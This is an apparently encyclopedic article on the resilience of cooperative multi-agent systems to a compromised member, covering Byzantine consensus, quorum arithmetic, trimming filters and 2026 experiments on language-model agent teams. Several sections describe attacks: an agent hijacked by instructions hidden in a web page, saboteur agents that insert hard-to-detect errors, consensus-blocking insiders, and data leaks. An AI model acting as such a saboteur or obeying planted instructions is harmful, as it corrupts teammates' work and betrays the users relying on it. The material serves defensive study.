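# Resilience of cooperative multi-agent systems to one compromised member

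## What counts as a compromised member, and how is the damage measured?

A cooperative multi-agent system is a group of separate decision-makers that pursue one goal and affect one another through messages, shared files or a common environment. The members may be flight computers that vote on a spacecraft's next command, robots that learn to carry a load together, or language-model agents, programs in which a large language model chooses messages and actions over several steps. Members can divide the work and catch each other's mistakes, but any member can also do harm from inside because the others act on what it sends them.

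A member is compromised when its behaviour works against the team's goal. It may be faulty, hijacked by an outsider, or misaligned, meaning it pursues a goal other than the team's. Honest members follow the agreed procedure and pursue the team's goal, though they may make mistakes. Computer scientists have worked on limiting the harm from compromised members since at least the early 1980s, at first for networked processors. The literature on teams of language-model agents is much younger but already large. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 197 works on the security of such teams.

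### A planner, two coders and a tester

A hypothetical team of four language-model agents, made up of a planner, two coders and a tester, maintains a company's billing software. The planner splits each request into two functions and gives one to each coder. The coders put their code in a shared folder. The tester runs it against tests written from the planner's description and reports either a pass or a list of failures. When all four members are honest, a coder's mistake usually adds one extra round, in which the tester finds the mistake and the coder fixes it.

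Suppose Coder 2 follows an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a web page. It writes an invoice function that passes every test but rounds each total down by a cent. Coder 1's function calls that function and uses its wrong totals. The tester sees no failure because no test covers rounding. The planner reads "pass" and closes the request, so the team ships a defect even though the other three members did their jobs.

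This team has n = 4 members, and a design meant to withstand one compromised member has f = 1. The team's topology is the pattern of who can send messages to whom. Here, messages go from the planner to the coders, from the coders to the tester, and back to the planner. That makes the planner a hub, a member through which the others' messages pass. Yang and colleagues classify attackers who control an ordinary participant separately from those who control the coordinator or the shared storage, so a hijacked planner would fall into a different class from a hijacked coder.

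The team also needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns several members' outputs into one result. Suppose three members estimate a job at 10, 12 and 1,000 hours. The mean is about 341 hours and the median is 12, so the choice of rule determines how much one absurd estimate affects the result. The billing team barely has such a rule for its code, because one member writes each function and a single tester checks it. A larger n helps in this way only when several members do the same job, so having four members gives the billing team little of this protection.

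### Fault models, from silence to lies

A fault model is an assumption about what a compromised member can do. *The consensus problem in fault-tolerant computing* (Barborak, Dahbura and Malek, 1993) surveys fault models ranging from processors that halt, through lost or late messages and wrong computations, to arbitrary behaviour. For teams of AI agents, a more useful scale also accounts for what the member knows and whether it adapts to its teammates.

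The mildest case is a member that stops. Schneider's *Byzantine Generals in Action* defines a fail-stop processor as one that halts before other processors can see an erroneous result, and whose halt they can detect. If Coder 2 fails this way, it goes silent, the planner notices, and Coder 1 takes over the work. The stopped member needs no knowledge of the system and does not adapt. With real agents, the halt is often harder to detect, because a stalled agent can look like a slow one for a while.

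Random error is harder to deal with because the member keeps sending messages. Coder 2 sometimes invents a library function without detecting the error, and its mistakes do not depend on what the others are doing. Experimenters can imitate such errors at a chosen rate. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, built a tool that intercepts one honest agent's messages and corrupts a set share of the lines in each, by default a fifth.

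A consistent bias also requires no knowledge or adaptation, but averaging over time does not remove it. If Coder 2's estimates scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 8 hours, the average of 16 independent estimates has a standard deviation of only 8/√16 = 2 hours. If Coder 2 instead always guesses 8 hours too high, the average is also 8 hours too high. In a four-member team that takes the mean of its members' estimates, this bias raises every team estimate by 2 hours for as long as Coder 2 stays.

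With stealthy error, the member knows the task and that others will check its work, and it picks mistakes they are likely to miss. Huang and colleagues produced such members by having a language model rewrite an agent's instructions so that it kept its normal function while introducing hard-to-spot errors. With GPT-4o, these saboteurs lowered team scores by 18.2 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 11.3 for blind corruption of messages. With the weaker GPT-3.5, they did slightly less damage than blind corruption, 11.4 points against 12.1, partly because they stopped following their instructions and complied when teammates asked for corrections. Both models are old now, but the pattern suggests that a knowing saboteur does more damage the more competent it is.

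Saboteurs also differ in how far they adapt. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tests three kinds of bad member in teams that learn by trial and error to maximise one shared reward. One acts at random. Another takes whichever action looks worst for the team at each moment, which requires access to the team's value estimates or action probabilities. The third trains against the team to learn a sequence of harmful actions. Similarly, for language-model agents, *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (2026) compares an attacker that is only instructed to obstruct agreement with one that learns a model of how its teammates respond.

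The Byzantine fault is the most severe type, because the compromised member may do anything. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease about generals who must agree on a plan by messenger while traitors among them "may do anything they wish". The main difference from milder fault models is equivocation, the sending of conflicting messages to different members. Coder 2 might tell the tester that the specification requires rounding down, and tell the planner that the tester asked for rounding down. The planner and the tester then have reason to doubt each other. A designer who assumes Byzantine faults assumes that the member knows the full procedure and can change tactics with every message.

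A Byzantine member can also stop, err at random or be biased in one direction, so a guarantee against Byzantine faults covers every fault ranked below them. The ranking is based on what a member is free to do, and the GPT-3.5 result shows that measured harm need not follow the same order.

### Error and malice can look the same

Equivocation, in which members receive conflicting information from the same source, can result from a hardware fault as well as a deliberate act. According to NASA's *System Agreement Failures*, a space shuttle was loading fuel in May 2008 when one of its four main computers disagreed with the other three. Three seconds later a second computer diverged, and during troubleshooting the last two disagreed as well. All four computers were healthy. A cracked diode in a unit that fed them data had shortened some of the electrical pulses on the shared line. Each computer's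 receiver had a slightly different sensitivity, so some received the same signal intact and others received it damaged.

Intent is even harder to judge in language-model agents. Coder 2 in the billing team meant no harm. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026) describes such an agent as honest but vulnerable, because it does not set out to violate the user's goals but mistakes text planted by an attacker for instructions. *PropGuard* (2026), a defence that uses a language model to diagnose suspect agents, traces a compromise to the agent itself, to a neighbour's messages or to corrupted tool outputs. Under its criteria, an agent should not be flagged for being genuinely uncertain or for weighing several views without pushing a wrong answer.

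Whether an honest mistake counts as a fault depends partly on the definition. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) classifies an agent that follows the protocol but gives wrong answers as both honest and Byzantine, and reserves "adversarial" for agents that break the protocol. It assumes that the reliable agents cannot tell the two kinds of agent apart.

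A worst-case design can leave that question open. It sets conditions that must hold whatever the compromised member does, so the member's motive drops out of the proof. There are usually three such conditions. Suppose the billing team must choose which of two versions to release:

- Agreement: all honest members settle on the same version.
- Validity: the task's rules permit that version, for example because it passed the required tests.
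- Liveness: the honest members do reach a decision eventually.

A team can easily meet any one of agreement, validity and liveness by giving up another. A team that always releases an empty file has agreement and liveness but not validity, and one that never releases anything cannot violate agreement or validity but lacks liveness. Meeting all three when a member lies takes extra members. The classical minimum for unsigned messages is n ≥ 3f + 1, where n is the size of the team and f is the number of compromised members.

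Motive still matters for repair, since retraining a misaligned agent is a different job from closing a hole in a web reader. It also affects whether f = 1 is a sensible assumption. If both coders run on the same model and read the same poisoned page, one attack compromises two members, and a proof for f = 1 no longer applies. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* that traditional models of distributed systems often assume well-defined failures, whereas a language model's failures can be matters of meaning and probability. Two honest coders may write different programs that are both right, and a protocol that compares outputs character by character would count this as a disagreement.

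### Holding up and bouncing back

Not every team needs a proof, and most experiments on AI teams report a score instead. Li and colleagues, whose definitions come from a study of 82,620 experiments, separate two things such a score might capture. Robustness is performance while the disturbance lasts. Resilience is recovery after it ends. In their notation:

$$J^{\text{robust}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\mathcal{U}}\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0\sim\rho_0}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,u}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

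$$J^{\text{resilience}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\mathcal{U}}\,\mathbb{E}_{s_u\sim\rho_u}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=t_u}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

Here π is the rule by which all the members choose their actions, r_t is the team's reward at step t, and γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes later rewards count for less. Each 𝔼 is an average, the outermost over disturbances u drawn from a set 𝒰. In the robustness formula, the team starts from an ordinary state s₀ and the disturbance keeps acting, so u appears beside π in the innermost average. In the resilience formula, the team starts at time t_u from the damaged state s_u that the disturbance left behind, with no further disturbance.

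A team can have one property without the other. Li and colleagues describe two simulated quadrotors, small four-rotor aircraft, that flew to the right area despite misleading sensor noise but could not hold their positions. They recovered and reached their goals once the noise stopped. Another pair coped with extra obstacles but sped up too much and overshot the goal when they started from an unfamiliar position close to it.

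An invented example shows why the difference matters. Two teams each close 10 requests a day when healthy. When a coder is compromised, team North drops to 8 a day and stays there even after a replacement arrives, because flawed code remains in the shared folder. Team South drops to 4 but returns to 10 as soon as the replacement arrives. Over ten days, North closes 80 requests whenever the replacement arrives, while South closes 100 − 6d, where d is the number of days before the replacement. South closes more than North only if someone replaces the coder within three days.

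Li and colleagues assume in their resilience formula that the disturbance ends. In a real team, someone has to find the compromised member first. Even then, Yang and colleagues stress that containment is not enough for recovery, because bad content may already be in memories, files and delegated permissions. They found that researchers test recovery less directly than prevention and containment. Many papers also use "robustness" and "resilience" interchangeably. Huang and colleagues, for instance, use "resilience" for the size of the performance drop while the faulty agent is still at work, which is robustness in Li and colleagues' terms.

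### Damage compared with what?

If a team with a compromised coder completes 78 tasks out of 100, that score means little until it is compared with the scores of the same team with no fault, one honest agent working alone, and the team with the bad member removed. The scores below are invented for two teams built from the same model and tested on the same tasks.

| Tasks solved out of 100 | Team X | Team Y |
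|---|---|---|
| No fault | 90 | 96 |
| One coder compromised | 78 | 83 |
| One honest agent alone | 80 | 80 |
| Compromised coder removed | 86 | 81 |

Measured against the fault-free score, X appears slightly more resilient, losing 12 points to Y's 13. Measured against a lone agent, Y does better. With a compromised coder, Y still scores 3 points more than the lone agent, while X scores less. Removing the coder separates the harm it does from the work it contributes. X would gain 8 points, so only 4 of its 12 lost points come from being short-handed. Y would lose 2 points, perhaps because it works to a tight deadline and the compromised coder still writes a good deal of sound code. On these scores alone, Y should keep the coder, but few owners would, because an average counts a function that leaks customers' card numbers as one failed task, the same as a misspelt label.

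To decide whether to build a team at all, an owner needs to know how it compares with a single agent, but researchers often leave that comparison out. Yang and colleagues identified 21 evaluations of attacks for which a single-agent version would have made sense, and only six included one. Huang and colleagues found that healthy teams beat a single agent by only about 5 points on average, and that a faulty member could reduce a team's performance to the single agent's level or below.

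Lee and colleagues' data allow the same comparison inside a team, because each agent answers once before any discussion. Seven agents, including one adversary that always claimed full confidence, then discussed their answers under a method that selects answers by self-reported confidence. On 30 commonsense questions, with every agent connected to every other, the stronger honest agents fell from 85% correct to 17%. On 100 mathematics problems, the strong agents fell from 81% to 50%, but the weaker honest agents rose from 23% to 49%. A comparison with "one honest agent alone" must therefore specify which agent, because the discussion hurt some honest members and helped others.

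Injected errors sometimes raise a system's score above its fault-free level. Huang and colleagues found this in a few settings, with a gain of as much as 12% in a debate system that judged texts.

Security papers often report an attack success rate instead of a task score, and Yang and colleagues found that the term means different things in different benchmarks. Even for the same kind of event, the rate can depend on the unit counted. If each of the ten messages in a run has an independent 10% chance of carrying a defect past the tester, the success rate is 10% per message and 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, per run.

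## How many honest members does a group need to agree despite one liar?

With ordinary unsigned messages, a group needs three honest members to reach agreement despite one liar, or four members in all. Attack success rates describe only the particular attackers and tests used, but for the narrower task of reaching agreement, computer scientists have proved results that hold against any attacker, as long as the number of compromised members stays within a stated limit.

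The number of honest members required surprised the engineers who first needed to know it. In the 1970s, they were developing SIFT, a fault-tolerant computer for controlling aircraft, at the research institute SRI International, and they assumed that simple majority votes would keep its processors consistent. Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, call that assumption naive and prove it wrong.

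### The Byzantine generals problem

Pease and colleagues start with a group in which every member holds a private value, such as a clock reading. The members exchange messages in pairs. At the end, all honest members must hold the same list of values, and the entry for each honest member must be correct. The entry for a compromised member can be anything. The honest members can then apply the same aggregation rule to the list and get the same result.

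Lamport and colleagues made the problem simpler by taking one entry of the list at a time. A commander sends an order to the other generals, its lieutenants, and a solution must meet two conditions:

- All honest lieutenants follow the same order.
- If the commander is honest, they follow the order it sent.

These are agreement and validity, applied to a single order. To build the whole list, each member takes a turn as commander.

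Suppose the planner in the billing team is the commander, and its order is either "release version A" or "release version B". The theory assumes that every message arrives unaltered, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that the receiver can tell when an expected message is missing. A team of AI agents can easily break these assumptions. For instance, if any agent can write to the shared folder under any name, the receiver no longer knows who sent each message.

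### Three members cannot withstand one liar

Leave the tester out for now. The planner sends its order to both coders, and each coder tells the other what it heard. Any of the three may be the liar, so consider three situations:

1. The planner is honest and orders A. Coder 2 lies to Coder 1 and says that the planner ordered B. Coder 1 must release A, because an honest planner ordered it.
2. The planner lies. It orders A from Coder 1 and B from Coder 2, and the coders truthfully report this to each other.
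3. The planner is honest and orders B. Coder 1 lies to Coder 2 and says that the planner ordered A. Coder 2 must release B.

In situation 2, Coder 1 receives the same messages as in situation 1 (A from the planner and "B" from Coder 2), so it cannot tell the two situations apart and releases A. Coder 2 receives the same messages as in situation 3, so it releases B. The two honest members therefore release different versions, and no rule for reading the messages could have prevented this.

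Pease and colleagues proved that further discussion does not help, even with an unlimited number of rounds. In situation 1, Coder 2 can keep sending whatever an honest coder would send after an order to release B. In situation 2, the planner can keep telling Coder 1 one story and Coder 2 the other. Lamport and colleagues give an informal argument similar to the one above, but they advise readers to distrust such reasoning because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. They refer readers to the 1980 paper for a rigorous proof.

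The same result rules out larger groups in which a third of the members are compromised. Suppose a procedure let six members withstand two liars. Three generals could then use it by each acting as two of the six members. A single traitor among the three would control only two members, so the procedure would work, and three generals would have withstood one liar. Since that is impossible, so is the six-member procedure. In general, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to withstand f liars.

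### What the fourth member adds

With the tester back, the group has four members, and each can send messages directly to every other. In the first round, the planner sends its order to the other three. In the second, each of those three tells the other two what it heard. Each then has three reports of the order, one from the planner and two second-hand, and follows the majority. If there is no majority, it follows a default that everyone knows in advance, such as "release nothing".

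The table shows one run in which Coder 2 lies and one in which the planner lies.

| Liar | Honest member | Order from the planner | Reports from the other two | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 2 | Coder 1 | A | Coder 2: B; tester: A | A |
| Coder 2 | Tester | A | Coder 1: A; Coder 2: B | A |
| Planner | Coder 1 | A | Coder 2: B; tester: A | A |
| Planner | Coder 2 | B | Coder 1: A; tester: A | A |
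| Planner | Tester | A | Coder 1: A; Coder 2: B | A |

As in the three-member group, Coder 1 receives the same messages in both runs, so it cannot tell whether Coder 2 or the planner lied. With four members, it no longer needs to know. When a lieutenant lies, the two honest reports outvote the false one. When the planner lies, all three lieutenants are honest, so they have the same three reports and reach the same result. If the planner had sent A to one, B to another and nothing to the third, all three would have found no majority and released nothing.

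To handle more liars, the members repeat the relaying for f + 1 rounds, where f is the number of liars. Each lieutenant passes on what it heard by acting as commander in a smaller version of the procedure. Lamport and colleagues credit Michael Fischer and Nancy Lynch with proving that every solution must allow for chains of messages that long. The number of messages needed to agree on a single commander's order rises steeply. The last round takes up to 6 messages with four members and one liar, up to 120 with seven members and two liars, and up to 3,024 with ten members and three liars.

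If some members cannot message each other directly, having enough honest members does not guarantee agreement. Dolev (1982), in *The Byzantine generals strike again*, proved that agreement is possible if and only if the number of liars, f, is less than a third of the number of members and less than half the network's connectivity. Connectivity is the smallest number of members whose removal cuts the rest off from one another, or n − 1 if all n members are directly linked. The second condition is needed because members without a direct link must rely on others to relay their messages. If a member sends copies of a message over 2f + 1 separate routes, f liars can corrupt at most f copies, so most arrive intact. With only 2f routes, there can be as many corrupted copies as intact ones.

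The billing team, as first described, needs one more link to withstand one liar, which requires a connectivity of 3. Even if all its links carried messages in both directions, the coders could reach each other only through the planner or the tester, so the team's connectivity would be 2. A direct link between the coders would raise it to 3. In a team where all messages pass through one hub, connectivity is 1, and adding members around the hub does not raise it.

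### Why 2f + 1 votes are enough

Many practical systems apply the same arithmetic through a quorum, the number of matching votes that settles a decision. Suppose a group of n members, f of them compromised, has a quorum of q votes. The compromised members may never vote, so q can be at most n − f, or the group might wait forever. The quorum must also be large enough to prevent two conflicting decisions. Any two sets of q voters share at least 2q − n members. If all of those were liars, they could vote for A in one set and for B in the other, and both would pass. The overlap must therefore contain at least f + 1 members, so that at least one is honest.

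Setting q = n − f gives n − 2f ≥ f + 1, which is n ≥ 3f + 1 again. In the smallest such group, the quorum is 2f + 1, and the overlap is

$$2(2f+1)-(3f+1)=f+1.$$

In a group of four with one liar, three votes settle a question. Any two sets of three voters share at least two members, and at least one of those is honest and votes only once, so two conflicting answers cannot both pass. In a group of three where two votes are enough, the two sets may share only one member. If that member is the liar, they can vote for both answers, and both can pass.

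### Signatures and a trusted counter

The three-member group failed because a coder could misreport the planner's order. Digital signatures prevent this by attaching to each message a code that only the sender can produce and anyone can check. If the planner sends Coder 1 a signed order for A and Coder 2 a signed order for B, the coders can show each other what they received. Both see that the orders conflict, and both follow the same default. They also learn that the planner lied, which they could not establish with the unsigned procedure.

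Lamport and colleagues extend the method to any number of members and liars. Each member that receives a new order adds its own signature and passes it on, for f + 1 rounds. An order with f + 1 different signatures has passed through at least one honest member, who will have sent it to everyone else. The network can also be much sparser, as long as the honest members can reach one another through other honest members.

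A compromised member could still resend an old signed order as if it were new, so messages need sequence numbers. A signature shows only who sent a message. If an attacker hijacks an agent through a web page, the agent will sign the attacker's instructions with its own valid key.

Getting the right answer from a vote is a different problem from agreeing on what one member said. Suppose several coders each calculate the same invoice total, and the customer's payment system takes the majority answer. To outvote f liars, the team needs f + 1 honest coders, or 2f + 1 coders in all, which is three for one liar. A fourth is unnecessary because only the payment system counts the answers, so a liar cannot tell different counters different things. If members sign their answers, they can all agree on the same list and count it themselves, without an outside counter. Lamport's summary of the 1980 paper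 gives 2f + 1 as the number needed with signatures.

The trusted counter lets the group manage with one fewer member only because the design assumes that the counter never fails. If the planner does the counting and an attacker hijacks it, three honest coders offer no protection, because the planner can announce any total. The coders also need the same input, or honest ones will give different answers. Lamport and colleagues considered connecting all processors to the same wire and found that this did not guarantee identical input, because some processors might read a weak signal as 0 and others as 1. The cracked diode on the space shuttle caused much the same problem 26 years later.

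### When messages can be late

So far, we have assumed that members can tell when a message is not coming, but on the internet they often cannot. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) showed that if messages can take arbitrarily long, no deterministic procedure can guarantee that a group will reach a decision when even one member may stop without warning. This is true even if nobody lies, because the other members cannot tell a stopped member from a slow one.

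Fischer and colleagues first show that some set of initial values leaves the outcome open. Suppose a group must choose 0 or 1, and its members' initial values always determine the result. Some sets of values would lead to 0 and others to 1. Changing one member's value at a time would eventually change the result, so there must be two sets that differ in a single member's value but lead to different results. If that member stops before sending anything, the others cannot tell the two sets apart and must decide the same way in both. At least one of the sets therefore leaves the outcome open. Fischer and colleagues then show that from any open position, some order of deliveries leads to another open position, so the group may never decide even though every message eventually arrives. They did not conclude that agreement is hopeless in practice, and suggested more realistic assumptions about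 timing or weaker requirements, such as reaching a decision with probability 1.

*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) presents a protocol that relies on a timing assumption only for liveness, meaning that the group keeps making progress as long as message delays do not grow without limit. Late messages can stall the protocol but cannot make honest members take conflicting decisions. A client, the user of the service, sends a request to one of several copies of a program, called the primary, which assigns the request a number and sends it to the other copies. The copies confirm the number to one another in two rounds of messages, using quorums of 2f + 1, and then carry out the request. The client accepts a result once f + 1 copies have returned it, because at least one of them must be honest. If the primary seems to have failed, the next copy in a fixed order takes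 over.

This protocol uses signatures but still needs 3f + 1 copies to tolerate f faulty ones, because message delays are uncertain. The group must be able to act after hearing from n − f of its n copies, since the f faulty ones may never answer. But the f copies that haven't answered may instead be honest and slow, in which case f of the copies that did answer may be lying. The honest answers must still outnumber the false ones, so n − 2f > f, which means n > 3f.

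Castro and Liskov built a file service this way, and in normal operation it ran only 3% slower than the standard unreplicated version. They also warn against protocols that rely on timing to stay correct. There, an attacker could slow down honest members, which is usually easier than hijacking them, until the others took them for faulty and expelled them. The same could happen in any team that removes members for being slow.

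The method requires all honest copies to be deterministic, meaning they give the same output for the same request and starting state. Honest language-model agents often word the same answer differently, so f + 1 identical answers may never arrive.

### Approximate agreement by trimming

For some decisions, the members only need to end up close together. If four members estimate a job at 10, 12, 14 and 100 hours, the mean is 34, but dropping the highest and lowest values brings it to 13. Dolev, Lynch and colleagues (1985), in *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, turned this kind of trimming into a procedure with a guarantee. In each round, every member sends its current value to all the others. It then takes the values it received and its own, drops the f highest and f lowest, and averages some or all of the rest. With four members and one liar (f = 1), each member averages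 the two values that remain.

Trimming keeps the result within the range of the honest values. For a value above the highest honest one to survive, more than f members would have to send values that high, and there are only f liars. The same holds at the low end. The range also shrinks when the liar tells different members different things, as in this round:

| Honest member's value | Value the liar sends it | Values left after trimming | New value |
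|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10, 12 | 11 |
| 12 | 12 | 12, 12 | 12 |
| 14 | 100 | 12, 14 | 13 |

The honest members started 4 hours apart and are now 2 hours apart. Dolev and colleagues prove that the gap at least halves every round when n ≥ 3f + 1, so six rounds in total bring these members within 0.1 hours of each other. The gap shrinks faster with more honest members. With ten members and one liar, it shrinks to at most an eighth of its size each round.

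Settling for approximate agreement does not reduce the number of members needed. Lamport and colleagues showed that three generals with one traitor cannot even agree to attack within ten minutes of each other if they must stay within ten minutes of an honest commander's order. When delays are unlimited, exact agreement cannot be guaranteed, but the trimming procedure still reaches approximate agreement with more than 5f members, which means at least six for one liar.

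The trimmed result can differ from the average of the honest values. The honest estimates of 10, 12 and 14 average 12, but trimming gave 13 because it removed the honest 10 along with the false 100. The liar could have had the same effect by reporting 14, which nobody would find suspicious. Trimming limits how far a liar can move the result, even if nobody identifies the liar. Engineers use it for the same reason when they combine model updates in federated learning.

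### Trimming when members see only their neighbours

In Dolev and colleagues' procedure, members hear from everyone. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, study members that hear only from their neighbours and do not know what the rest of the network looks like. The slides of *Toward Resilient Monitoring and Control of Distributed Cyber Physical Systems* describe their rule. Each member compares its neighbours' values with its own. Among the values above its own, it drops the f highest, or all of them if there are fewer than f. Among the values below its own, it drops the f lowest in the same way. It then takes a weighted average of the remaining values and its own.

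This rule can fail in a network that is well connected by Dolev's measure. In one example, six members form two triangles, and each member is also linked to one partner in the other triangle. The connectivity is 3, which is enough for exact agreement despite one liar if members relay messages in the right way. But suppose the members use the local rule with f = 1, and everyone in the first triangle starts at 10 and everyone in the second at 20. A member of the first triangle hears 10, 10 and 20, drops the 20, and stays at 10. A member of the second triangle likewise drops the 10 and stays at 20. The two groups never move closer, even though all six members are honest.

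LeBlanc and colleagues introduced r-robustness to describe networks that avoid this. A graph is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups with at least one member each, at least one group contains a member with r or more neighbours outside its own group. If r is larger than the number of values a member can discard on one side, two camps with different values cannot both ignore all outside values.

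The two linked triangles are not 2-robust, because each member has only one neighbour outside its triangle. Four members who are all linked to one another form a 2-robust graph. Of any two separate groups among them, the smaller has at most two members, so each of its members has at least two neighbours outside it. Adding links between the triangles until each member has two neighbours in the other triangle also makes the graph 2-robust. A member holding 10 then hears two reports of 20, drops one, and moves towards the other.

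Liars may also use their links to keep two camps apart, so the graph must stay robust without them. The exact condition for up to f Byzantine members is that the graph must still be (f + 1)-robust after the removal of any f or fewer members. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) restates this condition in terms of partitions. The fully linked group of four meets it for f = 1, since removing any one member leaves a triangle, which is 2-robust. Checking a large graph is slow because the number of possible groups grows so fast with its size. Building one is easier, because an r-robust graph stays r-robust when a new member is linked to at least r existing members.

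LeBlanc and colleagues also consider limiting the number of liars in each neighbourhood rather than in the whole network. A large network may then contain many compromised members, as long as no honest member has more than f of them as neighbours. Lee and colleagues apply the same limit to language-model agents, which score their neighbours' answers and drop the lowest-scoring ones instead of trimming numbers.

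### Wrong answers and wrong guesses about f

None of these results guarantees that the group will make a good decision. If the planner is honest but mistaken, the second condition of the generals problem requires the others to release the wrong version. When a faulty sensor sends a meaningless reading, the procedure ensures only that all honest processors use the same reading. Lamport and colleagues recommend several separate sensors for important inputs. With trimming, if every honest estimate is too low, the agreed estimate will be too low as well. Anand and Pappas, who applied trimming filters to language-model agents, note that an attacker could evade such a filter by proposing values within the honest range.

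Reaching agreement also does not keep a group's data secret. Castro and Liskov point out that a compromised copy can leak the data it holds to an attacker, even while the group's answers remain correct. In the billing team, a hijacked coder could send customers' card numbers to an outsider without casting a false vote.

All the guarantees also depend on f, which the designer has to assume. Castro and Liskov assume that copies fail independently. To make this plausible under attack, they recommend giving each copy a different implementation of the program, operating system, password and administrator, but they acknowledge that their method cannot mask a software error present in every copy. The billing team's coders have the same weakness if they share a model.

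Anand and Pappas observe that defenders rarely know the exact number of compromised members and have at best an upper bound. A cautious bound requires a larger group, with seven members to prepare for two liars and ten for three. If the bound is too low, agreement is no longer guaranteed. For example, in a team of four with two compromised members, the two honest ones may release different versions even if they follow the procedure perfectly.

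## Do language-model agents reach the agreement that theory allows?

Groups of small language models often fail to agree, even when agreement is possible in theory and sometimes even when every member is honest. The proofs in the previous section apply to members that follow a fixed procedure exactly, but language-model agents are usually given a goal instead. Several experiments in 2026 tested whether groups of such agents agree anyway.

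### Agreeing on a number

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a random starting number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to agree on one number. In each round, every agent sends all the others a number and a short justification, then votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two-thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds without a result. An agreement is valid if all honest agents hold the same number and one of them started with it. No agent gains more from one number than from another.

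If all members are honest, a simple program wins this game every time by having each member announce its starting number and then adopt the lowest one. When Berdoz and colleagues tested two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, without any attacker, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. The success rate also fell as groups grew, from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with 16.

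An earlier experiment suggests one reason why size hurts. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, had groups choose between two arbitrary options. They repeatedly picked one agent, showed it everyone's current choice and asked it to choose again. For nearly all the models they tested, the probability of choosing the first option was close to

$$P(m)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m)+1\right],$$

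where m is the share of agents that favour the first option minus the share that favour the second, and β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. Even when everyone agrees (m = 1), an agent still breaks ranks with probability 1/(e^{2β} + 1), which is about 1.8% for β = 2. If every agent chooses once per round, a group of four then has one such slip in about 14 rounds, while a group of 100 has nearly two in every round. Larger groups therefore need a stronger pull towards the majority, and for most models the pull weakened as the group grew.

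The wording of the instructions also mattered. Groups of the 14B model reached valid agreement in 75.4% of runs when Berdoz and colleagues told them that all agents were honest, but in only 59.1% when the prompt mentioned possible traitors, although there were none. The warned groups also took about twice as long to converge. The gap may overstate the effect of the warning alone, because the prompt without it also told the agents to trust one another.

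### Why the groups stalled

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four attackers to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents, with 25 runs for each number of attackers. The attackers could propose any number and argue for it, but they could not send different messages to different agents, pose as another agent or block messages. The paper shows the outcomes in a bar chart and does not give exact rates. A single attacker made valid agreement collapse, and in some settings every run timed out. False decisions, in which the game stopped without a valid agreement, stayed rare.

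The stopping rule explains part of this pattern. It counts the votes of all agents, including the attackers, whose instructions described a timeout as a win and voting to continue as usually their best choice. If no attacker votes to stop, the honest agents must supply all the votes:

| Attackers | Agents in total | Votes needed to stop | Honest agents who must vote to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 6 of 8 |
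| 2 | 10 | 7 | 7 of 8 |
| 3 | 11 | 8 | 8 of 8 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 8 of 8 |

With three or four attackers, one hesitant honest agent can keep the game going until time runs out. The honest agents also had a reason to hesitate, because their instructions said that all agents had to propose the same number to win, which an attacker can always prevent. But a separate voting instruction said that traitors might never agree and that this was fine. Berdoz and colleagues did not vary the voting rule or this wording, so nobody knows how many of the stalemates came from each cause.

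Attackers have a harder time causing a false decision, because even four of them need four honest agents to vote to stop too early. Like a quorum, the high threshold protects against wrong decisions but weakens liveness. For the billing team, a stalemate would delay a release, which is usually better than shipping the wrong version but could be worse if the release fixes a security hole.

The attackers' aim also kept false decisions rare, because they were trying to prevent agreement, not to get their own number chosen. If nine agents announce nine different numbers and one of them is an attacker that behaves like everyone else, any number the group picks could be the attacker's. No procedure can therefore guarantee a valid result under this game's definition.

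In some tasks, premature consensus is a more common failure than stalemate. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports premature consensus in 1,913 records of agents at work, and answers that kept switching or splitting in 834. In more than half of the premature cases, agents agreed because others did or treated the agreement itself as evidence. Agents have little room to make this mistake in the number game, because any honest agent's starting number is a correct answer.

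### Trimming the list before the model reads it

Anand and Pappas ran a similar game with 15 honest agents on a still smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B. All agents could message one another, but each saw only the previous round's numbers. The game lasted a fixed number of rounds, with no vote to stop, and a run succeeded if all honest agents held the same number at the end. With 15 honest agents, the condition n ≥ 3f + 1 allows up to seven attackers, but the groups often failed with two.

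Anand and Pappas then added a trimming filter, written in ordinary code, so that the model received only the numbers left after trimming. They set f to the true number of attackers. The table shows success rates over ten runs per setting. Temperature controls how random the model's output is.

| Temperature | Attackers | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 80% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 4 | 50% | 100% |
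| 0.5 | 2 | 10% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 4 | 0% | 90% |

Extra time did not replace the filter. With six attackers and no filter, no run succeeded, whether it lasted 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

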